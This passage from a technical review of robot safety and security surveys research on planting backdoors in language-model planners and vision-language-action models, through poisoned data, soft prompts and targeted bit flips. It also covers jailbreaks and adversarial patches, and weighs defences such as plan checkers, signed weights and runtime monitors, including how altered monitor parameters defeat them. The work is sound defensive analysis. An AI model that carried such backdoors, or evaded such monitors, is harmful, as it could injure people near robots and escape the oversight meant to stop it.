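Designers can reduce the conflict by keeping safety functions in a small, separate program that most patches do not affect. *Jiao* (2026) proposes a robot controller that does this. *Patchlings* (2026) describes a method for patching car electronics while they run. A patch adds about four microseconds, and the method is designed to keep tasks on deadline and reduce the testing needed afterwards. Its designers expect it to work in industrial control too.

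Strict access control can also delay urgent repairs. If a scanner fails at night, its replacement needs a new certificate before the other devices will trust it. ODVA has a profile that lets the new device find a server and request a certificate automatically. The server then has to distinguish a genuine replacement from a device that an intruder has plugged in.

Another solution is a repair mode, which could require a physical key, limit the arm to 250 mm/s and expire at the end of the shift. The switch that releases the brakes to free a trapped person should never require a login.

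If security measures stop the robot too often, staff may disable them. BSI's *Safety of machinery security aspects related to functional safety* gives the example of an attack that disrupts a machine's operation and leads someone to bypass a safety function. An intruder can thus defeat a safeguard without changing its settings, by causing false alarms until staff disable it.

Stopping the robot may itself injure someone. A gripper that needs power to stay closed drops its load when the power fails, while a spring-closed gripper keeps holding the load and any hand caught in it.

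Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting the power to a 150-pound (68 kg) humanoid may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 530 J, though only part of that would reach a person underneath. By comparison, a 15 kg robot moving at 1.5 m/s has only 17 J of kinetic energy. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* gives a similar warning about its four-legged robot, whose legs do not lock after a power cut, so it can slide, roll or fall on slopes and stairs.

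A graded response avoids some of these stops. In *Jiao*, the controller discards a single corrupted message and asks for another. If errors persist, it restricts operation and then brings the robot to a safe stop. If a speed limit looks suspicious, the controller could fall back on a low speed stored in permanent memory. An intruder may use the delay before a stop, though, so the settings need a full check before every start, when the arm is still and carries no load.

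### What tests and certificates cover

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause failures and observe the reaction. To test the speed limit, they could flip bits in one processor's memory, cut a wire or delay messages beyond the watchdog time, then measure how quickly the arm stops. If 300 randomly chosen faults all lead to a stop, the testers can be 95% confident that the controller misses fewer than 1% of such faults.

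That calculation does not apply to tampering, because an intruder looks for a change that works. A random fault is very unlikely to produce a complete configuration with a limit of 1,500 mm/s and a matching checksum, so testers have to construct such a file and load it. They should also try an old signed file and one from another robot.

Fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed messages, can find flaws that intruders could exploit. Nozomi Networks' *Fuzzing Protocol Implementations* reports ten vulnerabilities in an open-source library for PROFINET devices. The developer, RT-Labs, fixed all of them and added fuzzing to its development process.

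In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the system. The result depends on the access they start with, so a thorough test includes separate attempts starting from the office network, the robot's network, a technician's account, and full control of the main controller. A failed attempt shows only that one team did not succeed in the time available.

Buyers can easily confuse certificates that cover different things. The testing organisation TÜV Rheinland has certified CIP Safety for uses up to SIL 3, the second-highest of four grades of reliability against faults, but this certificate does not cover deliberate forgery. Teradyne Robotics, the parent company of Universal Robots, is certified to IEC 62443-4-1, according to Dodds. That part of the standard concerns how a company develops its products, so the certificate does not show that a particular robot resists attack.

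IEC 62443-4-2 covers the security functions of a product. Universal Robots plans to certify PolyScope X to level 1 of the standard, the lowest of four, which concerns casual or accidental misuse rather than a determined intruder.

Product certificates do not cover the values an integrator later enters. If the integrator signs a limit of 1,500 mm/s for an arm that should move at 250 mm/s, the certificates remain valid and the controller enforces the wrong limit.

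## Experiments that corrupt learned behaviour models

A behaviour model can make a robot dangerous even when its safety limits are unchanged, because the model determines which objects the robot picks up, where it carries them and whom it hands them to.

There are several ways to make such a model unsafe, and not all of them change the model itself:

| Cause | What changes | Would a signature check on the model file reveal it? |
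|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | The model's learned numbers | Yes, unless the change happens in memory after the file has loaded |
| Poisoned training data | The model, through the examples it learns from | No, because the supplier signs the model after the damage |
| Further training | The model, often with its owner's approval | It shows that the model has changed, but not whether it has become less safe |
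| Misleading text, speech or images | Only the model's input | No, because the model is unchanged |

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by altering its weights, poisoning its training data or controlling its training. The robot works normally until the trigger appears, so an acceptance test without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor. Further training counts as tampering only if nobody authorised it, but an owner's well-meant training can also damage the model.

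### A planner with a backdoor

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, Binghamton University, 2025) planted backdoors in household task planners built on language models. Such a planner turns a request for coffee into a list of steps for the robot. The language model usually runs on a central server, and each robot adds a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the model to that robot's job. The team assumed that the attacker supplies the soft prompt's training data or trains the soft prompt, but cannot access the server or the robot. The language model is unchanged, so inspecting its weights would not reveal the backdoor.

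The team tested seven open models with two trigger words each. The models scored 97.3 to 100% for producing the harmful plan when a trigger was present. Finding a knife, picking it up and cutting a hand each count for a third of this score, so a plan with only the first two steps scores 67%, though it could be the start of making a salad. But even if every missing step was the cut, a score of 97.3% means that about 92% of the plans included it.

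Without a trigger, the models scored 99.4 to 100% on "clean data accuracy", which measures only whether plans are free of harmful steps. To test whether the ordinary plans worked, the team ran plans from five of the models in a household simulator, on six tasks such as reading a book and turning on a light.

| Model | Attack score with the weaker trigger | Task success without a trigger, clean planner | Task success without a trigger, backdoored planner |
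|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 99.6% | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.9% | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 97.3% | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The backdoored planners did slightly better on average, probably because of variation between training runs. An owner who looked only at the averages would have no reason to suspect them. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more, in both directions. For Llama 2, success fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television.

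A badly made backdoor may also activate by accident. In a model given ten triggers chosen without optimisation, words that were not triggers produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Optimised triggers reduced this to 2.5%. A backdoor with unoptimised triggers is more likely to hurt someone unintentionally, but the robot's owner is also more likely to discover it.

For the physical demonstration, the team mounted a Universal Robots UR5e arm on a wheeled base beside a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. When asked to serve an apple in a request that included a trigger word, the robot planned to put the apple on the cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* lists one run on the real robot with the trigger and one without it, and the paper does not report the number of trials. The demonstration shows that an ordinary arm can carry out such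 a plan. This is unsurprising, because a kitchen robot needs the same movements anyway and only the target is different.

### Backdoors in vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models usually produce no written plan that someone could check before the robot moves. Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks in four groups. Many also use OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion weights.

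*BadVLA* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls training, such as a company that trains models for others. The attacker first trains the image-processing part of the model to represent scenes containing a trigger object very differently from other scenes. The attacker then trains the rest of the model only on scenes without the trigger, so it never learns how to act on the altered representation. In simulation, the corrupted OpenVLA models completed 93 to 100% of their tasks without the trigger and 0 to 5% with it. The arm started on its normal path and gradually drifted away, which would give a person beside it little warning.

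Several papers combine the two results into one attack success rate, capped at 100%:

A = (1 − T′/T) × C′/C

In one test in *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), corrupting the model reduced task success with the trigger from 97.18% to 9.86%, while success without it changed from 97.60% to 98.00%. The attack success rate calculated from these four figures is 90.2%. This rate counts all task failures alike, whether the robot swings towards someone, drops a cup or stops moving.

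Zhao and colleagues changed 68 bits in the trained OpenVLA model, about one in every 1.6 billion bits of its weights. Some of the changes turned an internal signal into a detector for the trigger object, and the others amplified that signal until it disrupted the arm's movements. The attack also worked on NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Flipping 68 random bits instead made the model fail at every task, with or without the trigger, which staff would notice immediately. The chosen changes were harder to notice because they reduced normal performance by at most 1.5 percentage points. The team assumed that an attacker could flip particular bits in a robot's memory and tested the consequences only in simulation.

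Making a robot do something specific is harder than making it fail. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, trained models on data in which 4% of the demonstrations showed an action chosen by the attacker. In simulation, a trigger produced that action in 58.4% of trials on average. On a physical Franka arm, the rate was 50%, but the arm completed only 60% of its normal tasks even without the trigger.

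For the model that Li and colleagues used on the arm, only one of the three attacks had lower physical results than simulated ones, although they write that their physical results were lower. The result for a backdoor that opens the gripper fell from 94% in simulation to 20% on the arm, while the result for the chosen-action backdoor rose slightly from 48% to 50%, and that for a printed patch rose from 25% to 42.5%. Simulation can therefore underestimate or overestimate an attack.

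*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used fewer poisoned examples. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, four models completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of simulated trials. For a small physical arm, the team recorded 200 normal demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. When the trigger object was present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its assigned task in 72. Without the object, it completed its assigned task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for a model without the backdoor.

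Huang and colleagues used only two bad recordings per task, but they also designed the trigger object with full access to the model and controlled how the model learned from the poisoned examples. In one simulated test, the attack's success rate was 86.4% with the designed object and 20.4% with an ordinary one. Someone who could only slip two recordings into a company's training data would probably do much worse.

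*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with less access, who can alter part of the training data but knows nothing about the model. The trigger is a small change in the arm's starting posture, so there is no strange object to notice. The paper suggests that the attacker could be a maintenance technician who resets the joints. On a small physical arm, with five models and five tasks, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without affecting normal performance. A technician could also raise the speed limit, but that would normally change the checksum of the safety configuration, while a different starting posture would not.

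Owners usually train a general model further on their own tasks, which might erase a backdoor. *BadVLA* reported that its backdoor survived, with attack success of 71 to 100% after training on new groups of tasks. However, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, measured an average success of 31.7% for the same attack after further training. They found that the parts of a model that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less during this training than the parts that produce movements. When they planted their own backdoor in the parts that changed less, attack success after further training was 95.3% in simulation and 79.8% on a physical Franka arm.

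The disagreement is puzzling because *BadVLA* also placed its backdoor in the part of the model that processes images. The teams trained on different sequences of tasks, which may explain some of the gap. In any case, an owner cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor, because the one built by Huang and colleagues kept 85% of its effect after 5,000 more steps on clean data.

| Experiment | Effect of the trigger | Test | Task success without the trigger | Attack success |
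|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Task fails | Simulation | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Task fails | Simulation | 91–99% | 90–100% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Task fails | Simulation | 95% | 95% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Task fails | Physical arm | Similar to a clean model | 80% |
| Guo and colleagues | Task fails | Physical arm | Similar to a clean model | Over 90% |
| Li and colleagues | Robot performs a chosen action | Simulation | 75% | 58% |
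| Li and colleagues | Robot performs a chosen action | Physical arm | 60% | 50% |
| Huang and colleagues | Robot performs a chosen task | Simulation | 87% | 78% |
| Huang and colleagues | Robot performs a chosen task | Physical arm | 60% | 58% |

If an attacker uses an object to trigger a backdoor, similar objects can partly activate the backdoor too. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, objects of the same type as the trigger and a similar colour reduced task success to between 65% and 83%. The attacker normally has to get the trigger in front of the camera, but if it is something common in a workplace, the robot may malfunction when the attacker is nowhere near it.

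### Safe behaviour lost through further training

Further training can also weaken safe behaviour that the supplier built in. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) is about this effect in models that handle both images and language. For example, a planner might be supplied with training that makes it refuse to bring a blade near a person, but become less likely to refuse after its owner trains it only on kitchen tasks.

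This can happen without a planted trigger, and the resulting behaviour may appear at any time. Training that deliberately weakens a model's refusals may also look like ordinary customisation, which could help an attacker avoid detection. The robot-arm experiments above measured whether the arm completed tasks, not whether it refused dangerous ones, so they don't help estimate how much safe behaviour a factory's own training might remove.

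### Deceiving an unchanged model

Someone who cannot alter the model can still try to mislead it. A planner that processes signs seen by its camera, or speech from anyone nearby, may treat a stranger's words as an instruction from its owner. The robot is still working as built, so comparing its model with the original does not detect the attack.

Early work studied jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a language model does something it would normally refuse. Al Nahian and colleagues cite three such studies from 2024, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, *BadRobot* and *POEX*, and classify them as attacks on real robots. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues warned in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) that jailbreaking can lead to harmful robot behaviour in real settings. Newer language models have replaced those of 2024, so the success rates from that time are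 a poor guide to current planners.

Misleading text that works on one model may fail on another. Li and colleagues tested a method that adds such text to the robot's instructions. In simulation, it froze the arm in 79% of trials with OpenVLA, 7% with a second model and none with a third.

Images can have a similar effect. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a Franka arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when a printed patch came into the camera's view. The arm moved to a position chosen by the attacker and stayed still. It resumed its task when the patch was removed and stopped again when the patch returned. On the LIBERO tasks, 79.3% of attempts failed with a physical patch designed without access to the model's internals, compared with 39.5% with an ordinary patch and 23.5% with no patch.

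Learned behaviour models often fail without an attack, so an attack's results need to be compared with that baseline. Li and colleagues counted every failed task as a success for their printed patch, which gave it a success rate of 42.5% on the physical arm. Their backdoored model failed 40% of its tasks on the same arm with no trigger present, so the patch may have caused few of the failures. However, in one of the failures counted for the patch, the arm crashed into a rubbish bin.

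### Harm within unchanged limits

A slow, light arm limits the harm that many bad plans can do, because the force of a collision does not depend on why the robot moved. In the contact model, an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg moving at 0.25 m/s hits a chest with 66 N, well under the limit of 280 N, and a forehead with 129 N, just under the limit of 130 N. If a corrupted model sent this arm straight at someone, a blunt gripper would be unlikely to injure them seriously unless it hit an eye or made them fall. They would also have a good chance of stepping aside at that speed.

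A knife removes this protection by concentrating the force. If 30 mm of a blade with an edge 0.01 mm wide touches the skin, the contact area is 0.003 cm². At the breastbone's brief-impact limit of 240 N/cm², the permitted force is about 0.7 N, or the weight of 70 grams. The same arm exceeds that force at 3 mm/s. A pain limit cannot predict how deep a cut will be, but an arm slow enough to stay within the limit would be useless for kitchen work.

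A hot liquid such as fresh coffee can scald a hand however slowly the robot pours it, and the force limit isn't triggered because the arm doesn't touch the person.

A heavy load is dangerous mainly because it can fall. If the 3 kg arm carries a 5 kg load at 0.25 m/s, their combined kinetic energy is 0.25 J. If the gripper opens one metre above someone's foot, the load lands with 49 J, almost 200 times as much. Li and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes the gripper open. The arm in their laboratory dropped a piece of fried chicken, but a factory robot might be holding something as heavy as a gearbox.

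Al Nahian and colleagues also trained a planner with a second harmful plan, which was to put a cat on a stove and switch the stove on. A robot can cause harm at a distance. For example, it could leave a stove on in an empty room without coming close enough to a person to trigger a protective stop.

Safety planes and tool orientation limits can keep a blade away from people if the integrator knows that the robot will carry one. A conventional robot's program usually makes this clear. A robot controlled by a behaviour model may pick up objects that nobody considered during the risk assessment, and the safety controller has no setting that distinguishes a knife from a spoon.

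### Access, factory robots and safety controllers

Many of these experiments give the attacker access that would be hard to obtain in a factory. *BadVLA* and Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training, and Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker controls individual bits in memory. The planner attack requires someone to corrupt the soft prompt and later get a trigger word into a request. An insider with that much access might find it easier to loosen a safety plane. Zhou and colleagues tested a more plausible scenario, in which the attacker only has to publish a corrupted general model and wait for companies to adapt it. Guo and colleagues' attack is also fairly realistic if a company trains on outside data.

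The physical tests used research models on table-top arms, with toys, cups and food. On two of those arms, the corrupted models completed only 60% of their normal tasks, and few factories would use such a robot in production. A more reliable model might also follow an attacker's plan more reliably, or it might be harder to corrupt. Al Nahian and colleagues say they tested only household tasks because there are no public planning datasets for industrial settings.

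The largest gap in the published results is how the safety controller responds to an attack. They report failed tasks and redirected objects, but not contact forces or protective stops. Al Nahian and colleagues did not report how they set the UR5e's safety limits, or whether any limit was triggered before the knife reached the toy hand. A more informative test would run a backdoored model on a cobot with validated safety settings and replace the toy hand with a device that measures force and pressure. Testers could then repeat the attack with a blunt gripper, a blade and a heavy load, and count how often the safety functions kept force and pressure within their limits.

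## Tests of defences for learned behaviour models

An owner can check that a robot is running the behaviour model its supplier approved, but this does not show whether the model is safe. Defences against a corrupted model therefore also include examining its plans, changing how it learns and limiting the robot's movements.

### Checking the stored model

The supplier signs a hash of the vision-language-action model's file. Each time the robot starts, secure boot verifies its programs, and one of those programs then checks the model's signature. The robot can refuse to start if even one weight has changed. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 14 GB, so the check takes about 14 seconds at 1 GB per second. This is acceptable at the start of a shift but not before every movement.

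The signature has to cover the weights, the file that scales the model's outputs, and any soft prompts. Many vision-language-action models output numbers between −1 and 1, and a small separate file determines how far the arm moves for each number. Doubling the values in that file doubles the movements without changing the hash of the weights. Soft prompts carried the backdoor in the MuTRAP experiment.

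The robot could detect later changes in memory, such as Zhao and colleagues' bit flips, by repeatedly hashing the weights while it works. At 100 MB per second, a full pass would take 140 seconds, so a corrupted model could control the robot for more than two minutes before the check detected the change.

Encrypted storage stops someone who removes the disk from copying the model. This is useful because some attacks, including bit flips, require detailed knowledge of the weights. Encryption does not help if an intruder has access to the running robot, which has to decrypt the model to use it, or if the model is open and anyone can download it.

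Attestation lets another computer find out what the robot has loaded. A fleet server sends the robot a random number, and a security chip in the robot signs that number together with the hashes of its programs and model. The random number prevents a robot with a swapped model from reusing an old answer. Attestation only detects a swapped model, so the server must also refuse to give that robot work.

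These checks all miss a backdoor that was in the model when its supplier signed it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that developers usually train such models in stages, first on general images and text and then on robot demonstrations. An attacker can interfere at any stage before the signature. If an integrator adapts and signs a general model with a persistent backdoor like the one Zhou and colleagues built, the signature is valid and attestation reports the approved model, but the backdoor still works. Signed records of where the data and the general model came from would help investigators trace the backdoor after an incident, but would not reveal it beforehand.

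### Checking plans before the robot acts

RoboGuard, by Ravichandran and colleagues, checks the plans of a robot whose planner is a language model. The designer supplies written rules, such as not physically harming anyone. A separate language model, which never sees the user's instructions, applies the rules to the robot's current map of places, objects and people. If a person is standing in region 1, it may produce this constraint:

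G(!goto(region_1))

G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not", so the robot must never go to region 1. An ordinary program then compares the plan with the constraints, action by action. If the plan violates any constraint, RoboGuard replaces it with one that complies.

The team proved mathematically that the final plan always satisfies the constraints. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model wrote the right constraints, and RoboGuard's failures came from missing or unsuitable ones. Some tests, for example, required RoboGuard to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

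In simulation, the team tried 70 harmful requests in three kinds of environment. The requests included driving into a person and knocking a shelf onto someone. Without RoboGuard, the strongest jailbreak succeeded in 92.3% of attempts. The team then gave the attacker increasing knowledge of the defence:

| What the attacker knew | Successful attacks with RoboGuard |
|---|---|
| Nothing about RoboGuard | 2.3% |
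| Whether RoboGuard accepted each plan | 2.5% |
| Its decisions and its map | 2.9% |
| Its decisions, rules and constraints | 3.8% |
| All of these | 5.2% |

RoboGuard therefore resists an attacker who knows how it works fairly well, but the attacker had only five rounds to improve each request. If every attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 13 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, so the robot should alert someone after a few rejected plans.

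RoboGuard blocked all 35 jailbroken requests and allowed all ten safe tasks in tests on a real Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot. With so few trials, the true rate of missed attacks could be as high as 8% and the rate of false alarms as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The safe tasks, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, were also easy to approve.

RoboGuard's rules are also safety parameters. For a simulated disaster-response robot, the team left out the privacy rule because the robot has to search for victims. Someone with access to the same settings could remove the rule against harming people, and RoboGuard would enforce only the rules that remained. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, because it would not keep the robot away from a person whom false camera input had left off the map.

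*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the team that built MuTRAP, presents a defence that needs no written rules. It uses a language model to judge whether a plan is malicious. The defence first cuts the description of the room down to the objects the plan involves, then judges one action at a time. After each safe action, another query updates the description. This is meant to reveal harm spread over several steps, as when a robot pours bleach into a cup, does some other chores and later serves coffee in the same cup.

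The team inserted 91 harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans and used six language models as judges. For comparison, each judge also saw the whole plan and the full description of the room in a single pass. The table gives the results for the three models that did best in the single pass. The false alarm figures are derived from the published precision, the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

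| Judge | Harmful plans caught, single pass | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | False alarms per 100 harmful plans, single pass | False alarms per 100 harmful plans, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 10 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 3 | 28 |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 7 | 43 |

With these judges, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than the simpler method and raised two to eight times as many false alarms. The judges flagged single steps as suspicious, such as approaching a bin, and classified wasteful actions as malicious. PROTEA did help the weaker judges. Phi-4, for example, caught only 51% of harmful plans in a single pass, and removing irrelevant objects raised the detection rate of such models by up to about 30% on the harder plans. A factory that changes its judge would therefore need to retest the method.

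False alarms would be a bigger problem in a factory, where almost every plan is harmless. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of safe plans, a factory that runs 1,000 plans a day gets about ten false alarms a day but may go years without a real attack.

PROTEA's resistance to an attacker who knows of the defence is unknown, because Altaweel and colleagues did not test one. Such an attacker could try plans on a copy of the judge until one passed. The team also assumed that the judge was trustworthy and that information about the room was accurate. None of their six categories of harm covers hitting or cutting a person, although one covers poisoning. The physical demonstration showed a UR5e arm carrying out a harmful plan by throwing away medicine, but did not show the defence stopping such a plan.

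Neither team reported how many seconds its checks take. RoboGuard queries a language model once per check. PROTEA makes two queries for each safe action, so a plan with 20 safe actions takes 40 queries, or 40 seconds if each query takes one second. People may have moved by then, so neither method can replace a scanner that stops the robot within a fraction of a second.

Vision-language-action models usually do not write a plan. For these models, *HazardArena* (2026) describes an alternative in which a separate model examines the camera image and the instruction, then either allows the proposed movement or makes the robot hold still.

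### Training a model to avoid hazards

Developers can also make safety part of the training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a model to complete as many tasks as possible while keeping violations below a limit:

maximise J subject to Cᵢ ≤ bᵢ

J is the expected reward for completing tasks, Cᵢ is the expected total of one kind of violation, and bᵢ is the limit for that kind. A collision, for example, adds one to the total at each time step in which it occurs. Training attaches an adjustable penalty to each kind of violation. If the model exceeds a limit, the penalty for that kind grows until it outweighs the reward for finishing the task.

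The team compared the result with FLaRe, a method that trains only for task performance, on three tasks in simulated homes:

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Violations per run, FLaRe | Violations per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

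Across the three tasks, violations fell by 84% while success rose slightly. In tests designed to make every model fail its task, this model averaged 2.2 violations per run, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

Eight violations per run would still be unacceptable if each one were a collision with a person. The limit also applies only to the average, so a model with no violations in 99 runs and 200 in the next would satisfy a limit of two. Zhang and colleagues found that their training greatly reduced the worst cases, but the hazards they simulated were narrow corners, fragile objects and dangerous equipment such as hot stoves, rather than people. They also ran the pick-up task on a physical robot, which avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation.

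The limit bᵢ is also a safety parameter, although it is never loaded onto the robot. The team set it at 20% of FLaRe's violations, or about 2.3 per run for finding an object. A limit of 50% would allow 5.8, and the team's tests showed that stricter limits led to fewer violations. If someone loosens the limit before training, the resulting model will be less safe but will still have a valid signature.

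Later work has improved on these results but has not removed the basic weakness. *ShieldVLA* (2026) separates ordinary work from recovery near unsafe states, and reduced violations by a further 57% on average compared with SafeVLA. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training like SafeVLA's makes safety a "soft objective", because nothing enforces a limit while the robot is working.

Safety training also does not ensure tamper resistance. The SafeVLA tests changed colours, lighting and materials, but an attacker can choose the one object that triggers a backdoor, or retrain the model to remove the safe behaviour. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses one deliberate attack, a printed patch that distracts a model from its task. The method retrains only the part of the model that processes images and adds no delay when the robot is running. It protects against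 misleading images but not against someone who can change the weights.

### Safeguards meant to survive further training

In 2024, researchers working on language models tried to make safe behaviour harder to train away. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, which rehearses the attack during training:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests.
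2. The training program simulates an attacker who trains the model further to remove the safeguard.
3. It measures how unsafe the attacked version has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. It also adjusts the weights to preserve the model's normal abilities, then repeats the process with other attacks.

TAR's safeguards resisted hundreds of steps of further training in its developers' own tests, which used up to 26 attacks. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to such tests could defeat both TAR and a similar method, RepNoise. Sometimes putting the attacker's training data in a different random order was enough. An attacker can try several orders and keep the best result.

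Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) confirmed the weakness in a broader test, *TamperBench*, which attacked 21 language models in nine ways and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's abilities. TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the original.

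These defences may be more useful against accidental damage. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, a tuned version of TAR reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.39 to 0.22. Another defence, Booster, reduced a different model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. An owner who trains a robot's planner on a few carelessly chosen examples is closer to this limited attack than to a full one.

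There appears to be no published test of TAR-style training on a robot. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists related work, including VLA-Forget, an unlearning method for vision-language-action models, and RETAIN, which aims to make further training of these models more robust. The language-model results would not carry over directly, because those tests measure harmful answers. A robot model may never refuse in words, so testers would have to measure whether it still avoids people after further training.

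### A trusted controller that takes over

Runtime assurance accepts that the learned controller may be wrong and limits what it can do:

1. The learned controller proposes a movement, such as driving forward at 1.5 m/s.
2. A runtime monitor measures the distance to the nearest person and calculates whether the movement is acceptable.
3. If it is, the robot carries it out.
4. If the movement would bring the robot too close to a limit, a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly checked takes over and slows or stops the robot.
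5. The learned controller regains control only when there is a comfortable margin again, so that the two controllers do not keep switching back and forth.

The monitor can stop a dangerous approach caused by a backdoor, a misleading sign or an ordinary mistake, because it works without identifying why the learned controller made a bad choice.

One common rule for the monitor is the barrier condition:

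ḣ ≥ −αh

Here h is the safety margin, which is the distance to the person, d, minus the smallest permitted distance, d_min. The symbol ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and it is negative when the robot and the person are getting closer. The constant α determines how quickly the margin may shrink. If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed v, then ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes

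v ≤ α(d − d_min)

Suppose α is 2 per second, the person is 1.0 m away and the minimum distance is 0.5 m. The robot may approach at no more than 2 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 1.0 m/s. The cap falls to 0.5 m/s at 0.75 m and to zero at 0.5 m. A robot that always drives at the cap halves its margin above that minimum about every 0.35 seconds, so it never quite reaches 0.5 m.

If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, their speed uses up part of the permitted approach speed. In the original example it uses up more than all of it, so the robot has to back away. The table shows how three kinds of tampering change the result at a true distance of 1.0 m:

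| Change | Highest approach speed, person standing still | What the robot may do if the person walks towards it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 m/s | It must back away at 0.6 m/s or more |
| Minimum distance altered from 0.5 to 0.1 m | 1.8 m/s | It may advance at 0.2 m/s |
| Sensor deceived into measuring 1.4 m | 1.8 m/s | It may advance at 0.2 m/s |
| α altered from 2 to 10 per second | 5.0 m/s | It may advance at 3.4 m/s |

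A monitor therefore has safety parameters of its own, and they need the same signatures and access controls as a speed limit. The least obvious of them, α, may be the most dangerous. With α at 10, a robot driving at 2.0 m/s does not have to slow down until it is 0.7 m from someone standing still. With the brakes and reaction time from the earlier separation example, it needs 0.8 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.8 m/s. The stored minimum distance is still 0.5 m, so a technician who checked only that value would find nothing wrong. To prevent the collision, the monitor also has to account for how hard the robot can brake.

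The protection also depends on the sensors and on where the monitor runs. A spoofed sensor or a delayed measurement can make the calculated margin too large even if every stored value is correct. If the monitor runs on the main controller with the behaviour model, an intruder who takes over that controller can switch the monitor off or send commands directly to the motors. Running the monitor on the safety controller avoids this, as long as stop commands do not pass through the main controller. However, a safety controller may be too simple to run a learned detector that distinguishes people from shelves. A designer can run the detector elsewhere and allow it only to make the robot more cautious, while a safety scanner enforces a fixed minimum distance.

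A distance monitor also cannot prevent harm that doesn't depend on distance, such as a fire from a stove left on or poisoning from bleach in a cup. Checking the robot's plans is better suited to these cases.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Stops | Only detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and signed weights | Loading of a swapped or edited model | – | Poisoning before the signature, later changes in memory, misleading input |
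| Encrypted storage | Copying of the model from a removed disk | – | Changes by an intruder on the running robot |
| Attestation | Nothing by itself | A swapped model or unauthorised further training | Poisoning before the signature, misleading input |
| RoboGuard | Most jailbroken plans that break its rules | – | Dangers missing from its rules or map, harmful details of a movement |
| PROTEA | Most harmful household plans, with a good judge | – | Plans that deceive the judge, harmful details of a movement |
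| Safety-constrained training | No tampering, though it reduces ordinary violations | – | Later changes to the weights |
| TAR and similar training | Some weak attempts to train safeguards away, in language models | – | Stronger further training, a swapped model |
| Runtime assurance | A dangerous approach to a detected person, whatever its cause | – | Harm at a permitted distance and speed, deceived sensors, altered limits |

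Combined defences help less if one cause can disable both, as with the two channels of a safety function. If a plan checker misses 5% of attacks and a distance monitor independently misses 1%, only 0.05% of attacks get past both. But if they use the same camera and it fails to detect the person in 1% of cases, both can fail in that 1%, which is 20 times as often. A monitor with its own scanner avoids this weakness, even if its rule is much simpler than the plan checker's.

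## Field records of software flaws, accidents and defeated safeguards

Experiments show what someone could do to a robot, but not how often it happens in workplaces. Flaw databases, accident statistics and surveys of bypassed guards give some idea, although they weren't designed to find altered safety parameters.

### Databases of software flaws

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group's first analysis covers data up to 16 November. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), 255 of the records concern robots specifically:

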